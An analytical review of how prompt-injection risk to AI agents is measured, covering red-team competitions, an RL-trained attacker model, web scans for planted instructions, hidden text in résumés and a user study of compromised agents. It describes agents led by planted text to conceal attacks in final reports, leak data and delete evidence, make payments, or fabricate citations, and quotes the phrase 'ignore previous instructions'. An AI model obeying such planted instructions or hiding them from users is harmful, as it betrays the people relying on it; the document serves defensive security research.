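Human attackers did less well individually than as a group. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the automated search, and the other two did worse than the search. Three self-selected people can't establish how good human attackers are, especially since they put different amounts of effort into different scenarios. Nasr and colleagues make most of these points. Their conclusion that human testing still finds attacks that automated testing misses is justified for the search they ran, but the search's 69% and the group's 100% don't measure the relative skill of software and a person.

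The competition's success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 43.7% succeeded with Spotlighting, which is meant to prevent injections. Several other defences also seemed to raise the success rate. Probably the defences did little, and the people who attacked the defended version had more practice or were reusing attacks that had already worked. The published tables also give 0.0% for three defended set-ups, including GPT-5 behind the Protect AI filter. Either those set-ups were not among the 29, or successes were so rare that the rate rounded to zero.

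### Attacks that also fool the final report

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with a more demanding rule for success. The organisers designed the competition with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, and it ran for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. Its 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools (18), write code (15) or operate a computer through its screen (8). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

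In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges to succeed. A program checked whether the agent had performed the harmful action. A language model then read the agent's final response and scored it from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, always including whether the response concealed the attack. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the model. The organisers based the passing score on their experience in earlier competitions and didn't tune it on this data.

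| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Harmful actions where the final response also passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 53% |

The last column shows how much the concealment rule affects the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its rate under the rule, so a benchmark that checked only actions would have reported the higher figure. For Opus 4.5, the rule excluded about three quarters of the harmful actions. A user might have caught those, but no users took part. The judge was a model looking for clues, and busy people reading a summary would presumably miss some of what it found.

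The success rates are shares of individual attempts, including drafts that entrants never submitted for judging. The models look much less secure when the results are counted by scenario. The final results cover 37 scenarios, because the organisers left out four from a trial round. Entrants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and even broke Opus 4.5 in 13 (35%), although only one in 200 attempts against it succeeded. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace, with little sign that attackers were running out of ideas by the end.

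Effort was uneven, as in the other human contests. Entrants moved freely between models and scenarios, and a few skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues argue that the uneven effort didn't determine the ranking, because most models faced 130 to 160 attackers and the number of attackers was not clearly related to the success rate. The organisers also hid the models' names, which should have stopped people from concentrating on a model with a weak reputation.

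A separate test supports the ranking. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model that could process them. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. The absolute rates are a weaker guide to ordinary use, because entrants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks of this kind.

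### A trained attacker on the same scenarios

OpenAI later used these scenarios to compare people with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the training in *GPT-Red* as a game between the model and a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when its injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. Both sides kept learning, so GPT-Red had to keep finding new attacks. The training took roughly as much computing power as the corresponding stage for OpenAI's recent production models.

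Wallace and colleagues removed the text that entrants had written, had models write replacements, and tested these on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as the human attackers, even though it had only one attempt and could not test its attack first. GPT-Red could try drafts on the target before submitting one. According to OpenAI, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

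This gap is much larger than in either of the 2025 comparisons, and in the opposite direction from Nasr and colleagues' result. Pooling probably explains part of the reversal. Wallace and colleagues describe their measure as an average success rate, so the 13% seems to represent typical human attacks, not the share of scenarios that the crowd broke collectively. That share would be higher, given that entrants broke 35% of scenarios even on Opus 4.5. GPT-Red had also trained against OpenAI's earlier models, probably including the target, while entrants didn't know which model they faced. GPT-Red is clearly a better attacker than a typical entrant, but it is less certain that it would beat several hundred people working together.

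OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red's average success rate fell below 4%. When Wallace and colleagues reran the stored human attacks on GPT-5.6, none worked, though the judge wrongly marked one as a success. Saved human attacks go out of date like any other fixed test. The result below 4% may also slightly overstate GPT-5.6's resistance, since the model was trained against this attacker. On attacks and scenarios kept out of its training, some of them chosen for their strength, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

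As of 2026, software is probably a better choice than human attackers for finding a way to make a particular agent do a particular forbidden thing. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. People supplied its objectives throughout. In a live test on an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, for example, OpenAI's staff came up with three goals, including cancelling another customer's order, and GPT-Red achieved all of them.

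### Searching a list and extending it

This distinction underlies Gaikwad's argument that automation can search a threat model but cannot widen it. The people who write a benchmark choose the harms, attacks and settings that their background has taught them to expect. At present that mostly means English prompts, American and British law, and Western institutions. An optimiser, however powerful, varies its attacks within the listed categories and cannot detect missing ones.

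Gaikwad therefore proposes two separate measures. One is how efficiently an attacker searches a stated threat model, where he accepts that automated attackers do better. The other is how quickly an evaluation finds harms nobody had catalogued, for which he wants evaluators from outside the developers' circles. Besides Anderson's work on cash machines, he cites pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. Decades after hospitals adopted the devices, a study found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device read as normal.

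Gaikwad agrees that developers can usefully wait for failures in the field and add them to the list, but points out that this depends on which failures get reported. Incident databases draw mainly on English-language news, so they are less likely to include a harm in rural Bengal than one in Boston. Faster patching would then mostly improve protection for people who already have it.

Software that can't go beyond a fixed list of dangers will miss any that aren't on it, which is close to true by definition. The same argument applies just as well to people. Entrants in both competitions earned prizes for reaching goals that the organisers had set, and an entrant who noticed an unlisted danger would have won nothing. Extending the list requires putting an open question to somebody who knows a different setting, and a prize contest with fixed goals doesn't include such a question, whoever takes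 part.

Gaikwad's small experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives this only limited support. He drew 100 requests from HarmBench and dropped 25 about copyright, because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones, which made it look safer in Yoruba. The other 75 requests, translated into five languages, produced 35 unsafe responses out of 375, spread across all five languages.

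| Language | Unsafe responses out of 75 |
|---|---|
| English | 0 |
| Hindi | 7 |
| Swahili | 8 |
| Bengali | 8 |
| Yoruba | 7 |
| Tagalog | 5 |

Gaikwad's significance test treats the 375 responses as independent, but they come from the same 75 requests, and as few as ten of those requests could account for all 35 unsafe responses. Comparing each request with its own translation avoids this problem. If language made no difference, a request that got an unsafe response in only one of two languages would be equally likely to get it in either. Eight requests got an unsafe response in Swahili but not in English, and none did the reverse, which would have a probability of 1 in 256. For Tagalog, the weakest case, the count is 5 to 0, with a probability of 1 in 32, so the difference between English and the other languages is probably not due to chance.

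The difference between English and the other languages could still come from errors in the labels, which no native speaker checked. The results would look the same if Llama-Guard-3-1B, the small model that assigned the labels, wrongly flagged 9% of harmless answers in the other languages and none in English. Gaikwad partly checked the machine translation, which changed no language's rate by more than 2.4 percentage points, but he acknowledges that he did not check the labels in this way.

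Even with perfect labels, the experiment would show only that known harms appear in languages the benchmark leaves out. Every request came from HarmBench's existing list, so no new category of harm could have emerged, and a program did the translating, attacking and scoring. Gaikwad says his thesis would fail if an automated attacker limited to an English-centred list found local harms as often as local evaluators do. That would be a good test, but his experiment has no local evaluators.

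Results in other languages aren't always worse either. Microsoft trained its Phi-3.5 models for safety only in English, but its red team also tested them in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well, though it gives no rates and says that languages with less training data need more study. Gaikwad's argument is most plausible for those languages.

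### Software that draws on outside material

An automated attacker can work from local material instead of the developer's list. For *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) collected 9,815 articles, in English, Spanish and Hindi, in which fact-checkers in the United States and India had examined false or misleading claims. Software grouped related claims into 501 recurring narratives, 314 of them from India, and mapped the people, places and events in each. GPT-4o then used each map to write a request for disinformation on that theme, and Cuevas and colleagues counted how often four models, including GPT-4o, complied.

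Several of the models complied more than 80% of the time in every combination of language and country. Grouping the claims raised success by an average of 14% over single claims, and the maps added a further 9%. The results by language were mixed, and the Llama models, for instance, resisted the Spanish requests better than the English ones. All four models date from 2024, so the rates are less interesting now than the method.

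An author who knew the language and the country reviewed every request before use, and four authors checked the judge model's labels on a sample of 200 responses. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.96 for the American sample and 0.65 for the Indian one. The lower figure came mostly from one reviewer who was more reluctant than the others to call a response a violation, so people who know the culture can still disagree about what counts as one.

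This is a partial counterexample to Gaikwad. Nobody at an AI company had to list those 501 narratives, and new ones can be added to the test whenever fact-checkers publish more articles. But Cuevas and colleagues had chosen disinformation as the category of harm in advance, and journalists had already found the false claims. The software extended the list by reading what local people had written, so anything they had not written about, such as a rumour that no fact-checker had covered, would be missing.

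Another approach is to give the attacker a less specific assignment. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that their instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to detailed lists of forbidden outputs. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions to name a harm broadly (physical harm), more narrowly (loss of life) or very specifically (one method of causing it). They did the same for psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy. One automated attacker used the resulting 45 versions in 22,500 attacks on five models.

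Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with the broad wording, 16.1% with the narrower wording and 17.3% with the most specific. These differences are small, though statistically significant, and the rise from 16.1% to 17.3% came entirely from psychological harm. Other features of the instructions had larger effects. The success rate was 21.7% when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. That comparison is weaker, because all the versions came from only five originals, which also differed in other ways.

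Feffer and colleagues conclude that "coverage is largely a design decision, not a discovery", and that an exercise can't rule out harms it didn't test for. Their review supports this better than their experiment does. The experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many new kinds of harm the attacker found, so it can't show whether software given broad instructions finds harms that weren't listed. It suggests that leaving the assignment open reduces attack success only slightly. No human attackers took part, so the effect on people is unknown.

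### Failures without an attacker

Most safety researchers assume a deliberate attacker, but some of the harms that attack benchmarks miss don't involve an attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe lessons from more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team had carried out by October 2024, covering over 100 products. The team specifies a user for each test, such as a scammer or an ordinary customer who means no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker does so deliberately.

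In one operation, team members held long conversations with a chatbot while playing people in distress, including a bereaved person and someone who talked about self-harm. They looked for replies that could worsen the person's distress. A fixed list of forbidden outputs works poorly for this because the same sentence can be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another. The team was still working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable replies from risky ones.

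In another operation, the team tested an image generator for gender bias. They wrote prompts that mentioned people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying gender, ran each prompt 50 times, and labelled the people in the images by hand. Fifty images are enough to reveal a strong stereotype but not a slight one, because the margin of error for an even split is about 14 percentage points. Bullwinkel and colleagues published sample images but no counts.

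The team had moved from fully manual testing to automating much of the work with PyRIT, its own open-source tool, which generates variations on a prompt, runs attacks and scores the responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models could make simple judgements, such as whether a response contained hate speech, but that human experts were needed to assess responses about medicine and cybersecurity. They also relied on people to decide which risks to test and to define new categories of harm. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) similarly concludes from other studies of red teaming that automation allows broader testing but lacks the context needed to identify real-world harms.

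The Microsoft report is one company's account of its own practice. It doesn't give separate counts of the failures found by people and by software, or show how many of each a benchmark would have missed. The testers were also only pretending to be distressed, and real users might say things the testers didn't think of. Still, the examples show that a test can miss a serious failure simply because it was designed around an attacker.

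The email assistant's attack success rate also leaves out failures that involve no attacker. In the earlier example with invented numbers, users gave the assistant 1,000,000 tasks a year and attackers compromised it 5 times. If it also sent a confidential message to the wrong colleague once in every 100,000 tasks, with no attacker involved, that would happen 10 times a year, twice as often as the compromises. The attack success rate would stay the same.

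## Measuring attacks and losses outside the laboratory

In a laboratory test, testers or contestants supply the attacks, so the results can't show how often real attackers target an assistant, how often they succeed, or what their victims lose. Researchers study these questions in the field in three main ways.

| Method | What researchers count | Denominator | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning the web | Planted instructions | Pages or websites scanned | Pages behind logins, unfamiliar wording, pages that show the instructions only to AI agents |
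| Observing deployed systems | Attacks that reach a product in use, or a decoy | Documents, tasks or days observed | Attacks that the detector doesn't recognise, and anything on other companies' systems |
| Collecting incident reports | Events that somebody noticed and reported | Usually none | Harm that nobody noticed, blamed on AI or wrote about |

An instruction planted on a page becomes a successful attack only if an agent opens the page and follows the instruction. Even then, the user may lose very little, as when the instruction only tells the agent to write its summary in German.

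### Instructions planted on web pages

In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Software first looked for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were harmless, because articles and research papers about injection quote the same phrases. Google then used its Gemini model to check whether the text looked out of place on its page, and people reviewed what was left.

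Google found pranks, requests for AI summaries to add context, attempts to get a business recommended over its rivals, and ways of keeping agents out. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google labelled attempts to steal data or delete files as malicious, and most of what it found looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners. It saw no significant use of the advanced techniques researchers had published in 2025. The archive leaves out most social media because its crawler skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling.

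Google also reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no counts and didn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots. If the cases were independent, the first scan would have needed to find about 90 of them for a 32% rise to be distinguishable from chance.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) do give counts for the same archive in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of the October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After reviewing the 27,860 matches, they kept 12,075 as real injections. These appeared on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, and on about one host in 87,000. The page count depends heavily on a few large sites. One instruction, to tell a story about some topic, appeared on 1,463 pages across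 two hosts.

Khodayari and colleagues then searched Censys and Shodan, which catalogue internet-connected computers, and raised the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. They retrieved only matching pages, so the larger total can't be used to calculate how common injections are, but it gives more evidence of what the injections were for.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
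| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The counts overlap because one injection can have several aims. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and protecting material as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have had injections with both aims. Many of the "offensive" injections probably came from site owners who wanted to spoil the output of any AI system that copied their pages. In the Common Crawl data, site operators planted 81% of the injections themselves, and visitors' comments accounted for less than 2%.

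The closest equivalents to Google's malicious category are the 13 attempts to steal data and the 157 attempts to make an agent run a command, such as one that deletes a database. These attempts were found on at most 34 hosts in total. If Google's category was similarly small, one site adding a few dozen pages could account for most of the 32% rise.

Some injections last a long time. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66% already contained one. That figure excludes injections that site owners had removed by October 2025. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone.

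Both scans started from known phrases, so they would miss an attack in unfamiliar wording. Khodayari and colleagues add that their method may miss injections in other languages, can't detect those inside images, and would miss instructions that a site shows only to AI agents. A careful attacker has good reason to hide instructions this way, so crude attempts may fill both datasets partly because they are easier to find.

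### How often the planted instructions work

To test the effect of these injections, Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 different injections. Each model received every page in four formats, ranging from plain text to the server's complete response, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read every output by hand and found that the models had followed the injection in 81 runs (1.6%).

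Models followed 3.9% of injections in plain text but 1.1% in HTML, where the page's code can reveal that its author hid the text. The rate for complete server responses was only 0.2%, partly because more than a quarter of those runs ended in an error, mostly from inputs too long for the model. Small models reading plain text had the highest rate, at 8%. Commercial models of undisclosed size followed the injection in 5 of 800 runs. In six runs across all models, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it.

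Together, the two results imply that an agent reading pages at random from the archive would meet an injection roughly once in 124,000 pages and follow one about once in 8 million. Real agents don't read at random. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, which should lower most users' exposure, but an attacker who manipulates search results can raise it for anyone asking a particular question. The 1.6% rate of following injections counts each injection equally, however common it is, and comes from a task in which the model couldn't send mail or spend money.

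*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns, both found by the security firm Zscaler, that did use search results in this way. In one, a fake documentation page for a Python library contained instructions for coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. In the other, a site imitating a cryptocurrency service contained instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative one. Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 different models. Four models made the payment, and two others rated the imitation site as legitimate, but only when they didn't have the real site for comparison.

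Those successes occurred in Zscaler's test, and Mascellino reports no payments by agents in real use. Investigators might be able to count the payments in a case like this because many cryptocurrencies record transactions publicly. They would still have to work out whether an agent or a human made each payment, since the site also tried to cheat human developers.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint found a web page with complete instructions for a PayPal transaction. Neither Forcepoint nor Google saw evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint thought shared wording across several sites suggested organised tools.

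### Hidden text in job applications

Researchers need a product's own records to see which attacks reach it, because web scans can't show this. Résumé screening is a convenient case because applicants have an obvious motive and recruitment systems keep the files. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from two databases at hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Its detector looks for text that a person couldn't see, such as white letters on a white page or type smaller than 4 points, then uses a language model to judge whether somebody hid the text to influence the screening. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

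More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instructions. Most of the applicants hid lists of skills, work experience or phrases copied from the job advertisement. Zhang and colleagues count this as injection too. If the term covers only planted instructions, such as "ignore previous instructions" followed by a glowing recommendation, the count drops to about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400.

General-purpose injection detectors did badly on these files. In a test set of 10,000 résumés, 100 of them manipulated, PromptArmor found 7 of the 100. DataSentinel found 87, but it flagged so many ordinary résumés that fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct. Developers had built such tools mainly to recognise commands, and a hidden list of programming languages looks like ordinary résumé text.

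Zhang and colleagues also found none of the machine-optimised strings that are common in laboratory attacks. This fits Google's observation that real attempts are crude. However, the detector may have misclassified some hidden gibberish as damage from file conversion.

They call the 1% a conservative lower bound, but their own checks suggest that it could be too high or too low. From a sample checked by hand, they estimated that 14% of the detector's alarms were false, which would reduce the 2,030 to about 1,750. They also checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both this detector and a second one had passed, and found nothing hidden. That result is still compatible with about 3% of those résumés containing something hidden, which would be about 1,800 undetected cases, compared with the 793 that the detector flagged in the same part of the data.

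In the database that goes back to 2019, the detector flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés until 2023. Many of those applicants were presumably trying to fool older software that matched keywords. The share rose to 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% by late 2025, back inside its earlier range. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers caught on. The share also fell in the newer database, but they estimate that the number of manipulated résumés kept rising because more people applied. Recruiters would therefore have more cases to deal with, but an estimate of the risk per application should use the share.

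The study can't show whether hidden text got anyone an interview, because the databases don't record hiring decisions and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test the attacks on live systems. In the laboratory, *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) found success rates from 6.8% for GPT-4o-mini to 93.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Rates also depended on the type of injection and the quality of the applicants. This range is too wide to estimate the number of successful attacks from the amount of hidden text found. Losses would be even harder to find, because the person most likely to lose is an honest applicant who misses out on an interview and never learns why.

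### What reaches an incident database

Incident databases collect harms that somebody has already reported. The best known is probably the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue to which anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Editors check the submissions and group those that describe the same event. A documented incident shows that a harm can really happen, and a good report also explains how, which a count of planted instructions does not.

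The number of incidents is much less informative. An event enters the database only if someone notices the harm, connects it with an AI system, and tells someone who publishes it. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an email assistant that handled 1,000,000 tasks suffered 4.5 compromises a year that nobody stopped. Suppose owners later notice one in five of these, suspect the assistant in half of the cases they notice, and get one in ten of the suspected cases published. The expected number of reports is 4.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045 a year, or one every 22 years. An assistant with a thousand times as many users and the same risk per task would produce 45 reports a year.

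The chance of publication also varies by place, given the bias towards English-language news that Gaikwad described. If a harm in one country is ten times as likely to reach the catalogue as the same harm in another, the first country will look ten times as dangerous even when both have the same number of victims. The web scans don't correct for this, because their search phrases also favour English.

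News coverage also changes over time for reasons that have little to do with risk. Journalists would report the first theft by a hijacked email assistant, but probably not the five-hundredth. A flat count of reported incidents could therefore hide a growing problem, and a sudden rise could mean only that journalists had become interested in the subject.

### Private chats in search results

Some incidents that reporters uncover would never appear in an attack benchmark. In 2025, ChatGPT users could create a link to share a conversation. The sharing window had a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with a smaller note saying that the chat could then appear in web searches. That July, the business magazine Fast Company reported that a Google search for part of the address used in these links returned nearly 4,500 conversations. In some of them, people discussed addiction, physical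 abuse or serious mental health problems. ChatGPT didn't display users' names, but some had typed details that could identify them.

Each user had chosen a chat, created a link and ticked a box, and the software had worked as described, so no attack was involved. OpenAI stressed that users had to opt in, but it removed the option within days. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, acknowledged that the option gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident. OpenAI also began asking search engines to remove the pages, but this could not recover copies that other people had already made.

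Search results can't show what the users understood. Some may have wanted an audience. Others may have thought "discoverable" meant anyone who received the link could open the chat, and the intimate subjects suggest that many didn't expect strangers to read their chats. To find out, researchers would have to ask the users, or watch other people use the same window and then ask them who could see the chat. To estimate how often the design misled people, researchers would also need to know how many saw the checkbox and left it alone.

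The measured size of the incident depended on who collected the data. In August the technology site 404 Media reported that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 of the shared conversations, more than twenty times as many as in the first report. An incident database would normally record all of these conversations as a single incident.

### Software flaws and the share that attackers exploit

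In ordinary software, attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reported in November that the bodies that catalogue publicly disclosed flaws had recorded more than 100,000 since January, over twice the total for all of 2025. The figure comes from the security firm VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cites VulnCheck's estimate that attackers consistently exploit about 1.4% of flaws. For flaws found by AI, the share was about 1% in July, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*.

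The number of exploited flaws can double even if the share exploited stays at 1.4%, because the total number of flaws is growing. Cornelißen gives the 2025 total as 48,150, and 1.4% of that is about 670 flaws, compared with 1,400 for 2026. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites a Google finding that the number of exploitations had also grown by almost 100%.

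Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, publishes counts of recorded and exploited flaws but deliberately gives no ratio of the two. More organisations can now issue catalogue numbers, which adds recorded flaws without adding attacks, so the exploited share can fall while users are no safer. Neither count measures harm, and even the list of exploited flaws includes each flaw only once, whether attackers used it against one company or ten thousand. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises security teams to set priorities by exploitation, exposure and business impact. This is close to the accounting of exposure, compromise and loss for AI agents.

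The other 98.6% of flaws aren't necessarily safe, and neither are injections, even though few have visibly hurt anyone. One problem is that attacks can go undetected. In November 2026 VulnCheck disclosed a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free system for medical records, and put vulnerable copies online in seven countries as decoys. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks came the day after the disclosure. By 27 November the decoys had recorded 1,053 attacks from 12 internet addresses, using eight flaws. On 4 December none of the eight was in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, so anyone who relied on that catalogue would have missed them all. VulnCheck sells this kind of intelligence, and decoys can't show whether attackers also got into a real clinic, but the attacks on the decoys clearly happened.

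The other problem is that attackers may not have started yet, as with the cash machines that Anderson studied. Google expects injections to become more common as agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work. This could happen quickly, since in conventional software 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). A software flaw usually affects one product until its maker fixes it, but Dziemian and colleagues' reruns of successful attacks showed that the same planted text can work against agents from many companies.

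The claim that attackers haven't adapted yet could explain any lack of victims, however long it lasted, so it is worth looking for evidence that could count against it. Researchers could also use decoys for this, by running email assistants with invented owners and fake bank messages, exposing them to ordinary mail and web pages, and recording every time one followed a stranger's instruction. Unlike with an incident database, they would know how many tasks the assistants had performed and wouldn't depend on victims noticing attacks. If a million tasks produced no compromise, the true rate would probably be below 3 per million, at least for the attackers active at the time and for assistants that received similar mail.

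## Experiments on whether people notice a compromised agent

Field records leave out attacks that victims never noticed. In an experiment, researchers plant the attacks, so they know about every one and can ask people afterwards what they saw. In the main experiment of this kind with AI agents, published in February 2026, 303 people used a research platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory) to do ordinary tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. When the only protection was a notice at the start, participants reported something odd in 8.6% of cases. The share of attacks they actually noticed may be lower, because the study had no attack-free tasks to show how often people report something odd when nothing is wrong.

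### Nine tasks with an attack in each

The researchers didn't tell participants that the study was about security, because that could have prompted them to look for attacks, just as Whitten and Tygar's instructions had prompted people to encrypt. A short tutorial encouraged participants to concentrate on their tasks as they normally would.

The secrecy was only partial, because a survey before the tasks asked participants how often they double-checked AI output and how confident they were of spotting problems in it. Every participant also received some form of security warning.

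The nine tasks placed attacks in what the agent read, what it remembered, or how it used its tools.

| Where the attack was | User's task | What the compromised agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Write cover letters | Spelled "University" as "Universität" because of hidden text in a job advertisement |
| Reading | Choose a job candidate | Exaggerated the qualifications of a candidate whose CV had an invisible layer |
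| Reading | Report on a depression questionnaire | Gave a patient a dangerously high risk score |
| Reading | Assess a programmer's code | Misjudged the code because of a planted comment |
| Reading | Answer a question from the web | Turned off its own search tool and made up citations |
| Memory | Find a software package | Recommended a malicious package from a poisoned guide |
| Memory | Book an appointment and a flight | Mentioned the user's heart surgery in the flight booking |
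| Memory | Answer email | Sent personal data to an attacker, then deleted the evidence |
| Tools | Compare two taxi fares | Added $10 to one company's price |

Users had very different chances of noticing a problem in these tasks. Anyone who read the cover letter could see the strange spelling, but someone comparing fares would have had to check the price elsewhere. The flight booking went wrong without an attacker, because the agent failed to keep two errands separate.

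Before the experiment, the researchers ran every attack ten times on GPT-4o, the model behind the agents, and 89 of the 90 runs (98.9%) succeeded. They did this to ensure that practically every participant would meet a working attack, whereas in a benchmark the attack success rate is meant to show how secure the agents are. However, the attacks might have failed more often in live sessions, where participants worded their own requests.

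All nine tasks would have taken more than two hours, so the researchers split them into three blocks of three and gave each participant one block. They assigned the blocks at random, except that the block with the medical and programming tasks went to people with relevant backgrounds. Each participant also received one of three warnings at random. The static notice appeared once, at the start. The persistent reminder put an icon and a short warning beside every reply. The interrupting alert appeared when the agent produced suspicious output and stopped the work until the user acknowledged the alert.

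Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, and earned €9 an hour. About 70% were under 35, 89% had a degree, and 39% worked in technical jobs. The researchers had started with 329 people and excluded 26 who finished suspiciously fast, ignored the instructions or gave useless answers.

### What participants reported

After the tasks, participants answered a questionnaire on whether they had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. The researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving a risk. The rate of risk perception was 8.6% with the static notice, 20.0% with the persistent reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert. Participants who answered "yes" or "unsure" also described what had seemed wrong. With the static notice, 2.7% of cases included a correct description of the attack, compared with 17.2% with the alert.

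The broader measure probably overstates how often participants noticed an attack, because someone who answers "unsure" may have had no suspicion until the question suggested one. Two questions later in the cover-letter questionnaire, participants also read that hidden content had manipulated a letter and were asked how serious this was. If the other questionnaires had the same format, participants knew about the attacks before they answered questions about their remaining tasks.

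The narrower measure, 2.7%, by contrast, probably leaves out some people who could have protected themselves, because a mailbox owner can stop an email that looks wrong without understanding prompt injection.

Neither measure shows how many attacks people would have stopped. Participants answered the HAT-Lab question after the work was finished, when the email agent had already sent the data, so a user who noticed then could at most have limited the damage. The 8.6% here is therefore not comparable with the figure in the earlier email assistant example, which assumed that somebody stops 10% of compromises.

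The study describes its percentages as shares of users, but its tables show that they are shares of answers. The tables list 183 people under the static notice, and three answers each makes 549. The reported 8.6% matches 47 of those answers, but no whole number of people out of 183 gives that figure. The other rates also fit shares of answers, with 36 of 180 for the reminder and 45 of 180 for the alert. Another table lists 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, presumably in at least one of their three tasks. Participants were therefore much more likely to report a problem at some point in the session than the headline figure suggests.

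The group sizes also differ between the description of the method, where random assignment produced groups of 101, 103 and 99, and the results table, which has 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303, and the published percentages match the table. Random assignment with equal chances would almost never produce groups as uneven as those in the table. The researchers may have recruited some of the static-notice group separately, in which case differences between the people in each group could explain part of the apparent effect of the warnings.

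### How many people such a comparison needs

Researchers can work out in advance how many participants they need to tell two detection rates apart. Suppose the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *p̄* is their average. The number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, which is the chance of finding a difference if the warnings are equally effective. The 0.84 sets the *power* at 80%, which is the chance of finding the difference if it is real.

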